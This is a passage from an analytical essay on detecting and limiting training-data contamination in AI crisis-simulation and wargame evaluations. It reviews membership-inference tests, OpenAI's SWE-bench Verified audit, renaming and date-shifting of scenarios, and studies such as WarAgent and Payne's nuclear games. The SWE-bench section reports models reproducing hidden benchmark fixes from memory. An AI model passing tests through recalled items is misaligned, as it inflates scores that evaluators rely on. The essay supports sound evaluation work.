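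*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of whether a passage was in a model's training data. The researchers trained more than 4,000 small models on different samples of text, so they could compare a passage's scores in models trained on it with its scores in models that were not. Even then, the AUC (0.5 is chance) stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Tests that use less computation are unlikely to do better, and no outsider can retrain a commercial model dozens of times to run this one.

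*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched seen and unseen passages for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of 18 tests reached 0.68. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66, but only 0.57 on text from the main stage of training. Purpose-built maths problems were far easier to detect than anything else and raised the averages. Crisis literature presumably resembles ordinary web pages and academic papers more closely, and on those the tests did little better than chance.

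Tests on single passages can be wrong in both directions. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that unseen text can look familiar if it is repetitive or made of frequent phrases, and training text can look new if it contains rare words. So a new briefing in stock diplomatic prose might test positive, while a declassified cable full of code words might test negative even though the model trained on it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of false positive for Min-K% Prob. It adds that an improved version, Min-K%++, needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 don't provide.

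The tests are also sensitive to small edits. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with others of similar meaning. Two of the tests then flagged only 2–8% of the edited passages as training data, at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 10% of unseen passages.

### Asking the model to continue the text

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first half of a published brief, asks for the rest, and compares the answer with the original, for example by measuring the longest string of identical words. A long match counts as a positive result, and so does a specific detail that the first half does not imply, such as the name "Ragnarök" for the scenario without Japanese bases in the CSIS invasion report. A model that supplies that name unprompted almost certainly trained on the report or on something written about it.

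A negative result is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a scenario. *OLMo-Detect* tested a completion prompt and a quiz that asks the model to pick out the original wording from altered versions. Both averaged an AUC of 0.49, which is chance. A model may know a text but be unable to recite it, or may decline to reproduce it because it is copyrighted. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a membership test detects a passage and how easily someone can extract it from the model, so a negative on one test can't confirm a negative on the other. Positive results can also mislead. If the second half of a brief quotes Kennedy's televised address, a model may reproduce the quotation because the speech appears in many other places.

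OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that persistent questioning reveals more than a single request. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check the fix it writes. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which is stated in the release notes.

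OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three closed models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit details that it had not given the other model, and could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new, problem-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

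All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2, given a hint about a missing username, produced a fix that also covered a missing password, as the original did. These details are hard to explain without prior exposure to the problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems gave such strong results, but the same procedure found fewer and milder cases on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so it does not produce strong positives everywhere. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks are broken, so a test with little contamination can still be a poor one.

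A wargame designer could copy the method by giving the interrogator the briefing, the outcome and the published commentary. But after 15 turns of hints, a capable model can work out a good deal about a crisis without remembering any of it. The designer should therefore run the same interrogation on unpublished crisis scenarios and count how often the judge reports a false positive.

### Why reworded commentary escapes these tests

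A bug fix has one exact wording, which a model either reproduces or doesn't, but the same advice about crises can be worded in many ways. For example, thousands of books, articles and lecture notes on the Cuban Missile Crisis argue, each in its own words, that a leader should leave the opponent a way out.

An overlap search that starts from a grader's sheet finds no long sequence shared with these documents, so they all look clean. A membership test checks one passage at a time, and each passage had only a small effect on the model. A new essay about Cuba would look nearly as familiar as an old one. Duan and colleagues found that even in ordinary unseen articles from Wikipedia and scientific archives, on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the training text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls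 exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason. In a completion test, the model has no single text to recover, so it writes a fluent version of the usual account that matches no original.

A model could therefore have learned a lesson thoroughly and still pass all three tests as if it had never been trained on it. The remaining tests measure knowledge of content, so they still work when the text has been reworded.

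### Asking which case it is

In an identification test, the tester removes the names, dates and places from a brief and asks the model which real or published case the brief describes. The tester then compares the model's hit rate with the rate expected from guessing.

In a hypothetical test, a tester prepares twenty stripped briefs and offers five possible cases for each. Blind guessing should get about 4 right. The model gets 12, a hit rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Blind guessing would produce 12 or more hits about once in 10,000 attempts.

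Some of the 12 hits are probably lucky guesses. If the model recognizes a share *r* of the briefs and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, its expected hit rate *h* is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = (*h* − 0.2)/0.8. For a hit rate of 60%, *r* is 50%, or ten of the 20 briefs.

| Hits out of 20 | Hit rate (95% interval) | Share recognized (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% (39–78%) | 50% (23–73%) |
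| 7 | 35% (18–57%) | 19% (0–46%) |
| 4 | 20% (8–42%) | 0% (0–27%) |

If a model gets 7 hits on 20 briefs, the tester can't rule out guessing. If it gets 4, the number expected from guessing, it might still recognize a quarter of the briefs. Twenty briefs are enough to show that a model recognizes many of the crises, but far too few to show that it recognizes none. Even with 40 hits on 200 briefs, the model might recognize up to about 8% of them, and few designers have 200 well-documented crises to choose from.

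The calculation assumes that a guesser has a one-in-five chance of being right, which is true only if the options are similarly plausible. If Cuba is the only option that involves missiles on an island, anyone with a general knowledge of history can pick it out. The wrong options should fit the brief almost as well as the right one. The tester should also include briefs for some invented crises and offer "none of these" as an option. If the model answers "Cuba" to an invented island crisis, its correct answers about Cuba are weaker evidence that it knows the scenario.

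The question may also prompt a connection that the model would not have made while playing. It is more worrying if the model makes the connection during play and the tester never learns of it. The briefing calls only for advice, so the model has no reason to name the case. The tester can ask afterwards, but the answer may be wrong. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognized the case, as it did with `edit_only`, but a model can also recognize a case without mentioning it.

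### Looking for recognition inside the model

With an open model, researchers can directly examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) took questions about a subject and wrote a version of each without the identifying names. They ran both versions through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This removes most of what the two versions have in common, such as grammar, and leaves roughly the effect of the name. These differences should point in a similar direction from one question to the next if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

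One study compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors invented for a benchmark, using ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The differences were more scattered for the invented authors in all ten models. However, Harry Potter is among the best-known subjects and the invented authors are among the least known, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a crisis scenario that a model only partly remembers. The study also used the layer of each model where the contrast was greatest, though it reports that a fixed choice of layer works about as well. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the others concern several authors, so part of the scatter may come from the variety of subjects.

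This method tests whether a model knows something about Cuba when the text names Cuba. In a crisis test, the tester wants to know whether the model also draws on that knowledge when the brief omits the name. One possible adaptation is to check whether the stripped brief shifts the model's activations in the same direction as the named one, and does so more than an invented crisis of the same type. Peleg and colleagues did not try this, and outsiders can't do it with a closed model because they can't see its activations. For closed models, persistent questioning of the kind OpenAI used is more practical.

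### Asking what happened next

In an outcome test, the tester asks the model, before any play, how the crisis ended or what analysts recommended. The tester should do this in a separate conversation so that the answers don't influence the game. The score is the number of correct details, and a correct detail counts as a positive if the model could not reasonably have worked it out from the brief.

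If a brief describes the Cuban missile crisis without names, a model that predicts the rival will back down may have guessed. If it predicts that the rival will withdraw its missiles in return for a secret promise to remove missiles from a third country, recall is a much better explanation. If the names are left in, any current model will pass a test on this crisis, so the test questions are informative only for less famous crises or for details found mainly in specialist works.

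For a war over Taiwan, a tester can ask only about commentary, such as what analysts advised about moving aircraft carriers close to the island in a crisis. An answer like "consult allies first" proves nothing, since almost any adviser would suggest it. Cancian and colleagues recommend sending bombers to Hawaii or Australia, which is more specific, though an air force planner might think of it independently. The tester can get a baseline by asking the same questions of experts who have not read the report. Points these experts also raise should not count as evidence that the model has seen it.

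A model's recall of outcomes and its recall of commentary are worth scoring separately, because knowing how a scenario ended affects play differently from knowing the usual arguments about it. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered both the problem descriptions and the fixes, and the fixes are what could directly help a model pass.

A positive result on any of these tests shows only that the model has retained some information about the scenario. Magar and Schwartz found that this doesn't necessarily raise its score. OpenAI had stronger evidence that memorization affected the score, because in the `edit_only` case the hidden tests required the exact detail the model had memorized. Graders of crisis scenarios rarely require such specific details.

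A tester also cannot measure inflation by comparing scores on recognized crises with scores on the rest. Suppose the model in the example averages 7.5 out of 10 on the 12 briefs it identified and 6 on the other eight. Recall may explain the difference, but famous crises also have better records, which lead to clearer briefs, and graders know them better. To separate these causes, the tester would need a second score for the same crisis, obtained when the model cannot draw on its memory of it. Testers usually attempt this by changing the names.

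## Renaming the countries and shifting the dates

If a model scores 8 out of 10 on a crisis with its real names and 6 on the same crisis with invented ones, the 2-point difference shows how much the model's memory of the crisis inflated the first score only if two conditions hold. The model must fail to recognize the renamed crisis, since otherwise it can use its memory in both versions. The new names must also not make the task harder in other ways, such as by hiding what kind of government the model is advising.

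### How renaming works

The designer begins with a table that pairs every name in the brief with a substitute. The table lists countries first, then leaders, cities, ships, treaties, newspapers and adjectives such as "Soviet". A program applies the table to the whole text, starting with the longest names. Otherwise it might replace "Germany" first and turn "East Germany" into "East Redland".

The designer shifts the dates by adding the same number of days to each. With an offset of 100 days, Kennedy's first briefing on the missiles in Cuba moves from 16 October 1962 to 24 January 1963, his televised address from 22 October to 30 January, and Khrushchev's announcement from 28 October to 5 February. The intervals stay the same, which matters because the players' options depend on how long ships take to arrive and missiles take to become ready. Some details then need correcting by hand, such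 as the American midterm elections, which would now fall on 14 February.

The procedure deliberately keeps everything else, including the distances, force sizes, alliances and order of events. A player needs these facts to make a decision, but a historian would also recognize the case from them.

### Renamed world wars

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether language models still rely on their memory of a war when its names are changed. In its main simulation, the models play the eight main countries on the eve of the First World War. It also simulates the Second World War and the Warring States period in ancient China. Each model receives a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. After a trigger, such as the assassination of the Austrian heir, the models choose actions round by round. They can mobilize,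 propose alliances, sign non-intervention treaties, declare war, send messages or wait.

Hua and colleagues compared the simulated alliances, war declarations and mobilizations with Wikipedia's account of history. The score measures how closely a simulation follows history, not how wisely the players decide. Recall undermines such a score especially directly, because a model that repeated the events of 1914 from memory would do very well.

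The disguise was thin. Britain became Country B, France Country F, the German Empire Country G, Austria-Hungary Country A, Serbia Country S, Russia Country R and the Ottoman Empire Country O. The United States kept its name. The only other substitutions listed were "two iron mines" for Alsace-Lorraine, the Allison Strait for the Dardanelles, and the King of Country A for the murdered archduke. Britain's profile describes a small island west of the other European powers, with a large colony, 46 million people and a navy bigger than the next two combined. Anyone who knows the period could identify Country B from that description, even without the initial.

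The researchers ran each setting seven times and scored it after six rounds. For the First World War, GPT-4 scored 78 out of 100 on alliances, 55 on war declarations and 92 on mobilization. The weaker models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did worse on alliances and much worse on war declarations. A world war broke out in every run.

To test whether the models were reproducing history from their training data, Hua and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 108 question-and-answer items about a false history in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War did not happen. If the model's output depended on what it had learned about 1914, at least some of the seven new runs should have stayed peaceful, but none did. They concluded that the simulation may not depend on the training data.

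The test does not fully support that conclusion. They report that fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5's reasoning, and its alliance score fell from 43 to 31. GPT-3.5 had also followed history the least closely of the models before fine-tuning. Its countries declared war in combinations such as Britain against France, so there was little historical recall for the false history to disrupt. GPT-4, which followed history most closely, was not included in this test.

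Because the false history also used real names while the simulation used letters, it could affect the players only if the model connected Country A with Austria-Hungary. A peaceful run would have been good evidence of recognition, but continued war could mean that the model did not recognize the case, that 108 items could not outweigh everything else it had learned about 1914, or that something other than memory, such as the instructions, caused the wars. The instructions described the simulation as a virtual war game and directed players to improve their country's chances of winning and survival.

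In another test, the researchers restored the real names and told the players to replicate the historical record. They scored these runs after two rounds. All three models now had the same alliance score.

| Model | Alliances: renamed, then real names | War declarations: renamed, then real names | Mobilization: renamed, then real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.78, 97.43 | 54.60, 14.17 | 92.09, 100 |
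| Claude 2 | 60.69, 97.43 | 16.76, 18.72 | 97.96, 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.28, 97.43 | 7.83, 13.19 | 78.06, 100 |

The players scored low on war declarations because they declared nearly all the wars of the entire conflict, while the answer key stops in early August 1914. The score is the number of correct declarations divided by the number of declarations that appear in either the simulation or the key. Each extra war therefore lowers the score, even if it took place later. A simulation with all five correct wars and ten others would score only 33 out of 100, so the low scores don't indicate poor memory.

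Hua and colleagues point out that the runs with real names settled quickly into the historical pattern and looked alike across models and repetitions, while the renamed runs varied and produced non-intervention treaties that never existed. The researchers take this as a sign that the models in the renamed runs were reasoning. But the test changed both the names and the instruction to copy history, and it scored the versions at different rounds. It shows how a simulation runs when models are told to repeat history. A model that has partly memorized the events of 1914 but has no such instruction could easily produce results between the two patterns. A version with real names and the ordinary instructions would have separated the effect of the names from that of the instruction to copy history. The researchers could also have asked the models which war they were playing.

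Other experiments with WarAgent give some evidence that the players used their briefings and did not only recite history, because changing the briefings changed what they did. When Hua and colleagues removed the old grievances between France and Germany from the profiles, the two countries no longer went to war with each other. When they gave the United States a more confident public mood, it proposed alliances to Britain and France in the first round of all three runs, which it did not do in 1914.

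Cutting Germany's armed forces to a third and tripling France's made no noticeable difference to when or whether they went to war. In another set of three runs, Hua and colleagues replaced the assassination with the news that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened. GPT-4's countries still formed the two historical blocs every time, but they did not fight. Recall of the history would explain both results. However, the first could also be due to GPT-4 giving little weight to numbers, and the second to the country profiles, which already describe who resents whom. The renamed simulations were clearly not pure recitation, but Hua and colleagues did not show that recall had no effect on them.

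### When renaming changes little

The models in WarAgent are long out of date, as are those in an experiment that is closer to a modern crisis test. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) takes the Taiwan scenario with the crippled destroyer and replaces the country names with colours, as wargamers have long done. The experiment was designed to test whether attitudes to particular countries made a model's advice less consistent, not to detect contamination.

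Each of five models wrote 20 recommendations to the president in its own words. The researchers compared every pair of recommendations using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They then averaged the differences:

inconsistency = average of [1 − *B*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)] over all pairs

Here *B* is the similarity of two answers, and 20 answers make 190 pairs. Identical texts have an inconsistency of 0 and unrelated texts about 1. To calibrate the scale, the researchers had a model rewrite ordinary answers to factual questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that the answers differed somewhat in substance.

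They ran this 20 times for each model in the opening crisis and in each of two continuations, one with a conciliatory China and one with an expansionist China. Only three of the 15 comparisons between real names and colours showed a significant difference: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both continuations and GPT-4o mini in the conciliatory one. With real names, Claude's advice varied less when China was expansionist, but with colours it varied more.

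This does not show whether the advice was good, or even whether it stayed the same. Suppose a model recommends escorting the destroyer in all 20 answers about China and withdrawing the fleet in all 20 answers about Red. Its inconsistency is low in both versions, although the new names have reversed its advice. To test for inflation, someone would have to grade both sets of answers with the same scoring sheet.

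Even if the advice really had stayed the same, it would be unclear whether the names didn't matter or the models recognized Taiwan despite the colour names. The original briefing mentions the USS *Ronald Reagan*, an air defence identification zone, a maritime militia, military activities with Japan and Australia and, in the expansionist continuation, a plan to "reunite the motherland". Replacing only the names of countries leaves many of these clues in place.

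Shrivastava and colleagues also moved the same incidents to other real disputes, including Ukraine, the Norwegian Arctic and the waters around Cyprus, and varied the adviser's role and which side it advised. They turned off the randomness in the models' word choice and masked the country names before comparing the answers. For four of the five models, the advice varied about as much across these versions as it did when the models answered one briefing repeatedly with moderate randomness.

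The four models were OpenAI's, and GPT-3.5 reached that match only at a higher level of randomness. This is slight evidence that commentary specific to Taiwan did not drive the advice. As the researchers acknowledge, though, the comparison assumes all the disputes call for the same decision, and a model's knowledge of each dispute may affect its answer.

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses a more elaborate procedure. It tests whether models can predict how a public controversy or conflict will develop, using five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok, the threatened delisting of the computer maker Super Micro, and President Trump's tariffs. A model reads a timeline up to a certain day, then estimates the probability of later events and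 predicts when they will happen.

The designers disguise each timeline as follows:

1. A program replaces all names, longest first, and shifts every date by one random offset of up to 180 days in either direction. It then repairs doubled or garbled substitutions.
2. Three language models act as auditors and try to identify the event and its period. Their result counts as "high" if an auditor names the event, "mid" if it names only the type of event, and "low" if it is wrong.
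3. After a "mid" result, the designers replace more names or draw a new offset and repeat the audit, up to five times.
4. A final pass compares the disguised text with the original and repairs passages that no longer make sense.

The audit improves on WarAgent by testing the disguise before any player sees it, but its release rule is unclear. The printed algorithm rejects an event as soon as any auditor identifies it, while the text suggests that the designers revise such an event and release it once no auditor can identify it. The algorithm also keeps revising after a "mid" result, which is good enough for release under the text's rule, but it lets the event through if the result is still "mid" after five rounds. It doesn't repeat the audit after the last revision or the final repairs, either of which could introduce a new clue, although people do check the released material.

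When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' scores on the probability questions rose by an average of only 1.0 point out of 100. A one-point rise means that the weighted average error in the estimated probabilities fell by one percentage point. A model that answers 50% to every question scores 50 on this scale, and the best model scored 75. Wang and colleagues conclude that these forecasts don't rely on memorized identities.

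Whether that follows depends on whether the models had read about the events. If an event happened after a model's training cutoff, the model has no outcome to recall, so renaming the countries should barely change its score, even if renaming is useless for preventing recall. Wang and colleagues don't list the six models' cutoffs. The tariff timeline covers 2,930 days, about eight years, so it must begin by 2018. All six models had probably read about its early part, but they may have read little or nothing about the most recent developments.

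An average can hide the effect of this mixture. If memory helped by 5 points on one event and not at all on the other four, the average gain would be 1.0 points. A more informative analysis would report the effect of the real names separately for questions whose answers became public before each model's cutoff and for those whose answers became public after it.

The 1.0-point figure also covers only the probability questions. Wang and colleagues argue that memory cannot help with the date questions, because a model that answers with the true date will miss the shifted one. They confirmed that answers on the real calendar score very poorly. But every date is shifted by the same amount, so a model that recognizes the event can work out the offset. In the Cuban example, a model that recalls Kennedy speaking on 22 October and reads that the president spoke on 30 January can add 100 days to every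 other date it recalls.

### When real names lower the score

A small gap between the two versions can also come from two larger effects that cancel out. The clearest example is in finance, where researchers often test trading strategies on old news, and a model's training data may already include what happened to the company.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 classify headlines as good or bad news for a company. They then simulated buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news, first using the original headlines and then with the companies' identities replaced. The real names could affect the result through look-ahead bias, which is the advantage of training data that covers what happened later, and through distraction, which is the effect of the model's general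 knowledge of the company on how it classifies the headline.

Anonymized headlines gave better results than the originals for news from the model's training period. Glasserman and Lin assume that knowledge of the future can only improve results, so they infer that distraction hurt them more than look-ahead bias helped. The effect was stronger for large companies, about which the model presumably knew more. The difference was not statistically significant for later news. They take this to mean that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, although too little data could also explain the lack of significance.

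In a crisis test, the same reasoning gives

score with real names − score with new names = gain from recall − loss from distraction

If recall adds 3 points and distraction subtracts 2, the gap is 1 point, and a tester who attributes that gap to recall alone will underestimate the inflation by a factor of three. If distraction subtracts 4, the real names lower the score, and the tester may conclude that there was no contamination. The 1.0-point gain in SocietyBench could also be the net result of recall and distraction.

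The comparison with finance has limits, partly because a headline is one sentence with a narrow question attached and the market supplies a clear result. In a crisis, an adviser often needs to know about the country, so that knowledge may distort advice less than a company's reputation distorts the reading of a headline. Knowledge of the outcome can still distract, as with the model that predicts Khrushchev will back down and does not plan for a refusal. The finding about large companies suggests that this distraction may be worst in the most famous crises, where recall is also strongest.

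### Recognizing a crisis from its structure

A model can recognize a crisis from a few ordinary facts, even after the countries are renamed. As an invented example, suppose a model knows 500 well-documented crises. One in 20 concerns an island, one in 10 involves nuclear missiles, and in one in 5 a distant great power protects a small ally. If these features were independent, one crisis in 1,000 would have all three, so a brief with all three would match an average of only about 0.5 crises besides the true one. Real features tend to occur together, so more cases would remain, but a brief of several pages contains many more than three such facts.

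Geography is probably the hardest clue to hide. A democratic island 160 kilometres from a much larger country that claims it is recognizable as Taiwan whatever the designer calls it. Multiplying all the force numbers by the same factor preserves their ratios, so a navy bigger than the next two combined remains so. The order of events can be just as distinctive, and shifting the dates preserves it by design. An example is an assassination followed by an ultimatum with a short deadline, a partial acceptance, and then one mobilization after another.

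Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, show how well models can do without the real names. They took 27 historical events, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Korean War and the partition of India, and had a language model retell each in ten fantasy or science fiction stories that leave out the real people and places. In one, the Great Depression becomes an energy failure on the planet Xylos, where citizens rush to withdraw their stored energy and the leader cuts off trade with other worlds.

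The researchers then had other models interpret the stories under three sets of instructions. A "historian" had to determine whether the author was alluding to a real event. A "critic" and a "deep reader" only had to analyse the story in depth.

| Model | Historian | Critic | Deep reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 26% | 26% |
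| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 8% | 9% |

Each figure is the share of stories for which the model named the right event. The model had no list of options, so lucky guesses were probably rare. The two right-hand columns are closer to a crisis test, in which nobody asks the player to look for a historical parallel. They don't count cases where a model recognized the event but didn't mention it.

These stories are in one way easier to identify than a neutral brief, because their writer planted clues so that informed readers would see the connection. Ahuja and colleagues say the stories are not subtle. But they are also harder in that they replace the technology, the geography and sometimes the planet, whereas a renamed Cuba brief still has missiles, an island and a naval blockade. Every story had a hidden event, so the results don't show how often a model would find a parallel where none exists.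 The results also don't include separate figures for each event, so the rate for the Cuban Missile Crisis is unknown.

Even a single name can help a model identify the real event behind a scenario. When the researchers added an author's name that suited the culture of the event, such as an Indian name for an event in India, GPT-5's rate as a deep reader rose from 45% to 57%. A designer who calls the leader of an invented power "Marshal Volkov" therefore gives the model a clue to the real country. Using colours or letters as country names avoids this problem, provided the letters aren't the countries' initials.

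Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, identified far fewer stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt did not ask about history, and GPT-5 identified more than either. A disguise that works on one model may therefore fail on a stronger one. The models used for an audit should be at least as capable as the model under test, and a designer who reuses a renamed scenario with a newer model should run the identification test again.

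The result of that test can also help in reading the gap between the two scores. Let *I* be the inflation when a model recognizes a case, and *q* the share of renamed briefs that it still recognizes. If it recognizes every brief with real names, and the names have no other effect, then

gap = *I* × (1 − *q*)

In the grading example, recall added 3.5 points to the score of a player with mediocre judgment. If this player still recognized 45% of the renamed briefs, as GPT-5 did with the allegories when given no hint, the gap would be 1.9 points. At 93%, GPT-5's rate when asked to look for history, the gap would be about 0.25 points, and the tester would miss nearly all of the inflation. The rates for a real set of briefs could be quite different, so there is good reason to measure them. The formula also becomes unreliable when *q* is close to 1, because a small error in the gap then produces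 a large error in *I*.

A designer can lower *q* by removing details that don't bear on the decision, rounding the numbers, and replacing distinctive episodes with others that have the same effect. The remaining clues are the facts the decision depends on, and changing those produces a different crisis. If the small ally in the Cuban crisis were landlocked, for example, the scenario would be much harder to recognize, but the player could no longer impose a naval blockade, and most of the published advice about Cuba would no longer apply.

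## Writing new scenarios

A designer who can't disguise a famous crisis can write one that nobody has published. The training text then can't contain the briefing, an outcome or a verdict on how to play it. But it may contain plenty of good advice for a crisis that works the same way, so the designer also has to check which parts of the new crisis are new.

### Three degrees of novelty

Suppose a designer invents Corrin, an island democracy of nine million people 200 kilometres from Tessara, a much larger state that claims it. Tessara's coast guard starts stopping ships bound for Corrin and calls the stops customs inspections. Corrin has enough gas for eleven days. The player advises the president of Aldmark, a distant naval power that sells Corrin weapons but has never promised to defend it.

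A new scenario that reuses the Taiwan blockade CSIS played 26 times for *Lights Out?*, with different names and details, will pass both an overlap search and a completion test because none of its wording has been published. A model that has absorbed the literature on Taiwan can still recommend escorting merchant ships and rationing gas, and warn that a blockade may grow into a large war, while barely using the briefing.

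Changing the arrangement of forces and interests is more effective. For example, Corrin could have the stronger navy, Tessara could import most of its grain through Corrin's main port, and Aldmark could have defence treaties with both. Memories of Taiwan would then mislead the player about who can hold out longer, which is the central question. General knowledge about blockades would still help, but the player would have to work out how it applies, which is largely what a judgment test is meant to measure.

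A new dilemma is the highest degree of novelty and the hardest to write. In this version, Corrin's elected government has secretly asked Tessara to impose the blockade, because rebellious army officers are waiting for a shipload of weapons. Aldmark has a treaty that obliges it to break any blockade of Corrin, and the officers, who hold the capital's radio station, are loudly demanding that it do so. The player has to decide whether to break a blockade that an ally requested, and how to refuse without revealing the request. The usual advice on blockades is little use here, but parts of the problem are familiar because international lawyers have long argued about intervention by invitation. A dilemma with no familiar parts may not exist, and players might not understand one.

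A designer can check how new a crisis is before testing anyone. The designer describes the crisis to a model in a single sentence, such as "a large state blockades an island democracy that it claims", asks for the best possible advice, and grades the answer on the real scoring sheet. If the answer earns 6 points out of 10, a player can earn 6 points without the briefing, however original the briefing is. A low score is harder to interpret, because the crisis may require fresh thought or the sheet may only reward trivial details.

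### Countries named after colours

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation with invented countries, stayed close to the real world. Eight nations interacted for 14 simulated days, with one language model playing all eight in each run. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear strike. The five models tested, including GPT-4, are now several generations old.

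Rivera and colleagues named their nations after colours but wrote their goals and histories as simplified, anonymized versions of real countries. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. One scenario began with no incident, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. The last two drew on real incidents, so they had new names and details but largely familiar situations. The neutral scenario left more room for novelty, since it gave the players no incident to recognize and the story depended on their own moves. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of what those moves had led to, so a language model also wrote much of what the players read.

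Rivera and colleagues measured how far the nations escalated. Memory may have shaped the behaviour they recorded, but it could not have inflated a score for how well the nations played, because the study did not give one.

### Payne's two superpowers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, State Alpha and State Beta. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, before seeing the other's choice.

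The players chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne adapted the list from the escalation ladder of the strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 divided the path to nuclear war into 44 steps. The players saw a description of each option but not the number Payne used to rank it.

Four of the seven scenarios are a test of alliance leadership, a race for rare earth deposits, a threat to the government's survival and a standoff Payne describes as Berlin-style. In two more, a rising power challenges a dominant one, and in the last, each side fears the other is about to strike first. All seven use the same two states. Payne writes that the early Cold War, from about 1958 to 1962, inspired them.

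The resemblance is strong. President Alpha is young, charismatic and Harvard-educated, has suffered early setbacks in foreign policy and worries about looking weak. Premier Beta rose from humble origins in the party and combines peasant shrewdness with ideology and bravado. The profiles don't name Kennedy or Khrushchev, but a reader who knows the period will think of both. Harvard is also a real university, although the country is supposedly invented. Alpha's nuclear doctrine is "flexible response", a term associated with Kennedy's administration. Alpha has 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347, while Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), which announced the study to general readers, has an illustration captioned "President Kennedy and his robot ExComm", after the committee that advised Kennedy on Cuba.

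The arrangement of forces is therefore mostly old, but the scenarios vary more in how new they are. A mining concession that goes entirely to whoever holds more territory when the permits expire is an unusual stake. The mutual fear of a first strike is a familiar subject, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) has a chapter on it. A model that connects Alpha with the United States can do so in all seven scenarios, so they are not seven independent tests.

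Payne anticipates the objection that the players were matching Cold War patterns instead of reasoning. He thinks some historical grounding is desirable, because states unlike anything in the training text would test a different and perhaps less relevant ability. He also had each model play both sides, and reports that its style persisted. His main argument is that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and in ways one would not expect from the real Cold War, including all-out nuclear war within four or five turns.

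Swapping sides would expose a model that plays the American part whenever it is Alpha, but not one that brings the same Cold War ideas to both parts. The departures from history are better evidence, though mainly about whether the models recalled outcomes. A model repeating the end of the Cuban crisis would have stopped short of using nuclear weapons, but one drawing on commentary might not have, since strategists of the period wrote at length about limited nuclear strikes. Payne mentions this literature as one possible reason the players treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

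Copying Kennedy would also have been a poor strategy under these rules. Broadly, the side that acted more aggressively in a turn gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that held back to give the opponent time to reconsider, as commentary on the Cuban missile crisis tends to recommend, would lose territory. GPT-5.2 played much like this in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

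GPT-5.2's early restraint could come from the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis or, as Payne suggests, from later training that rewards harmless-sounding answers. His results can't separate the two. The model's change of style in scenarios with deadlines suggests that it was responding to its briefing, though Payne concedes that those scenarios also differed from the rest in other ways.

### What the players wrote

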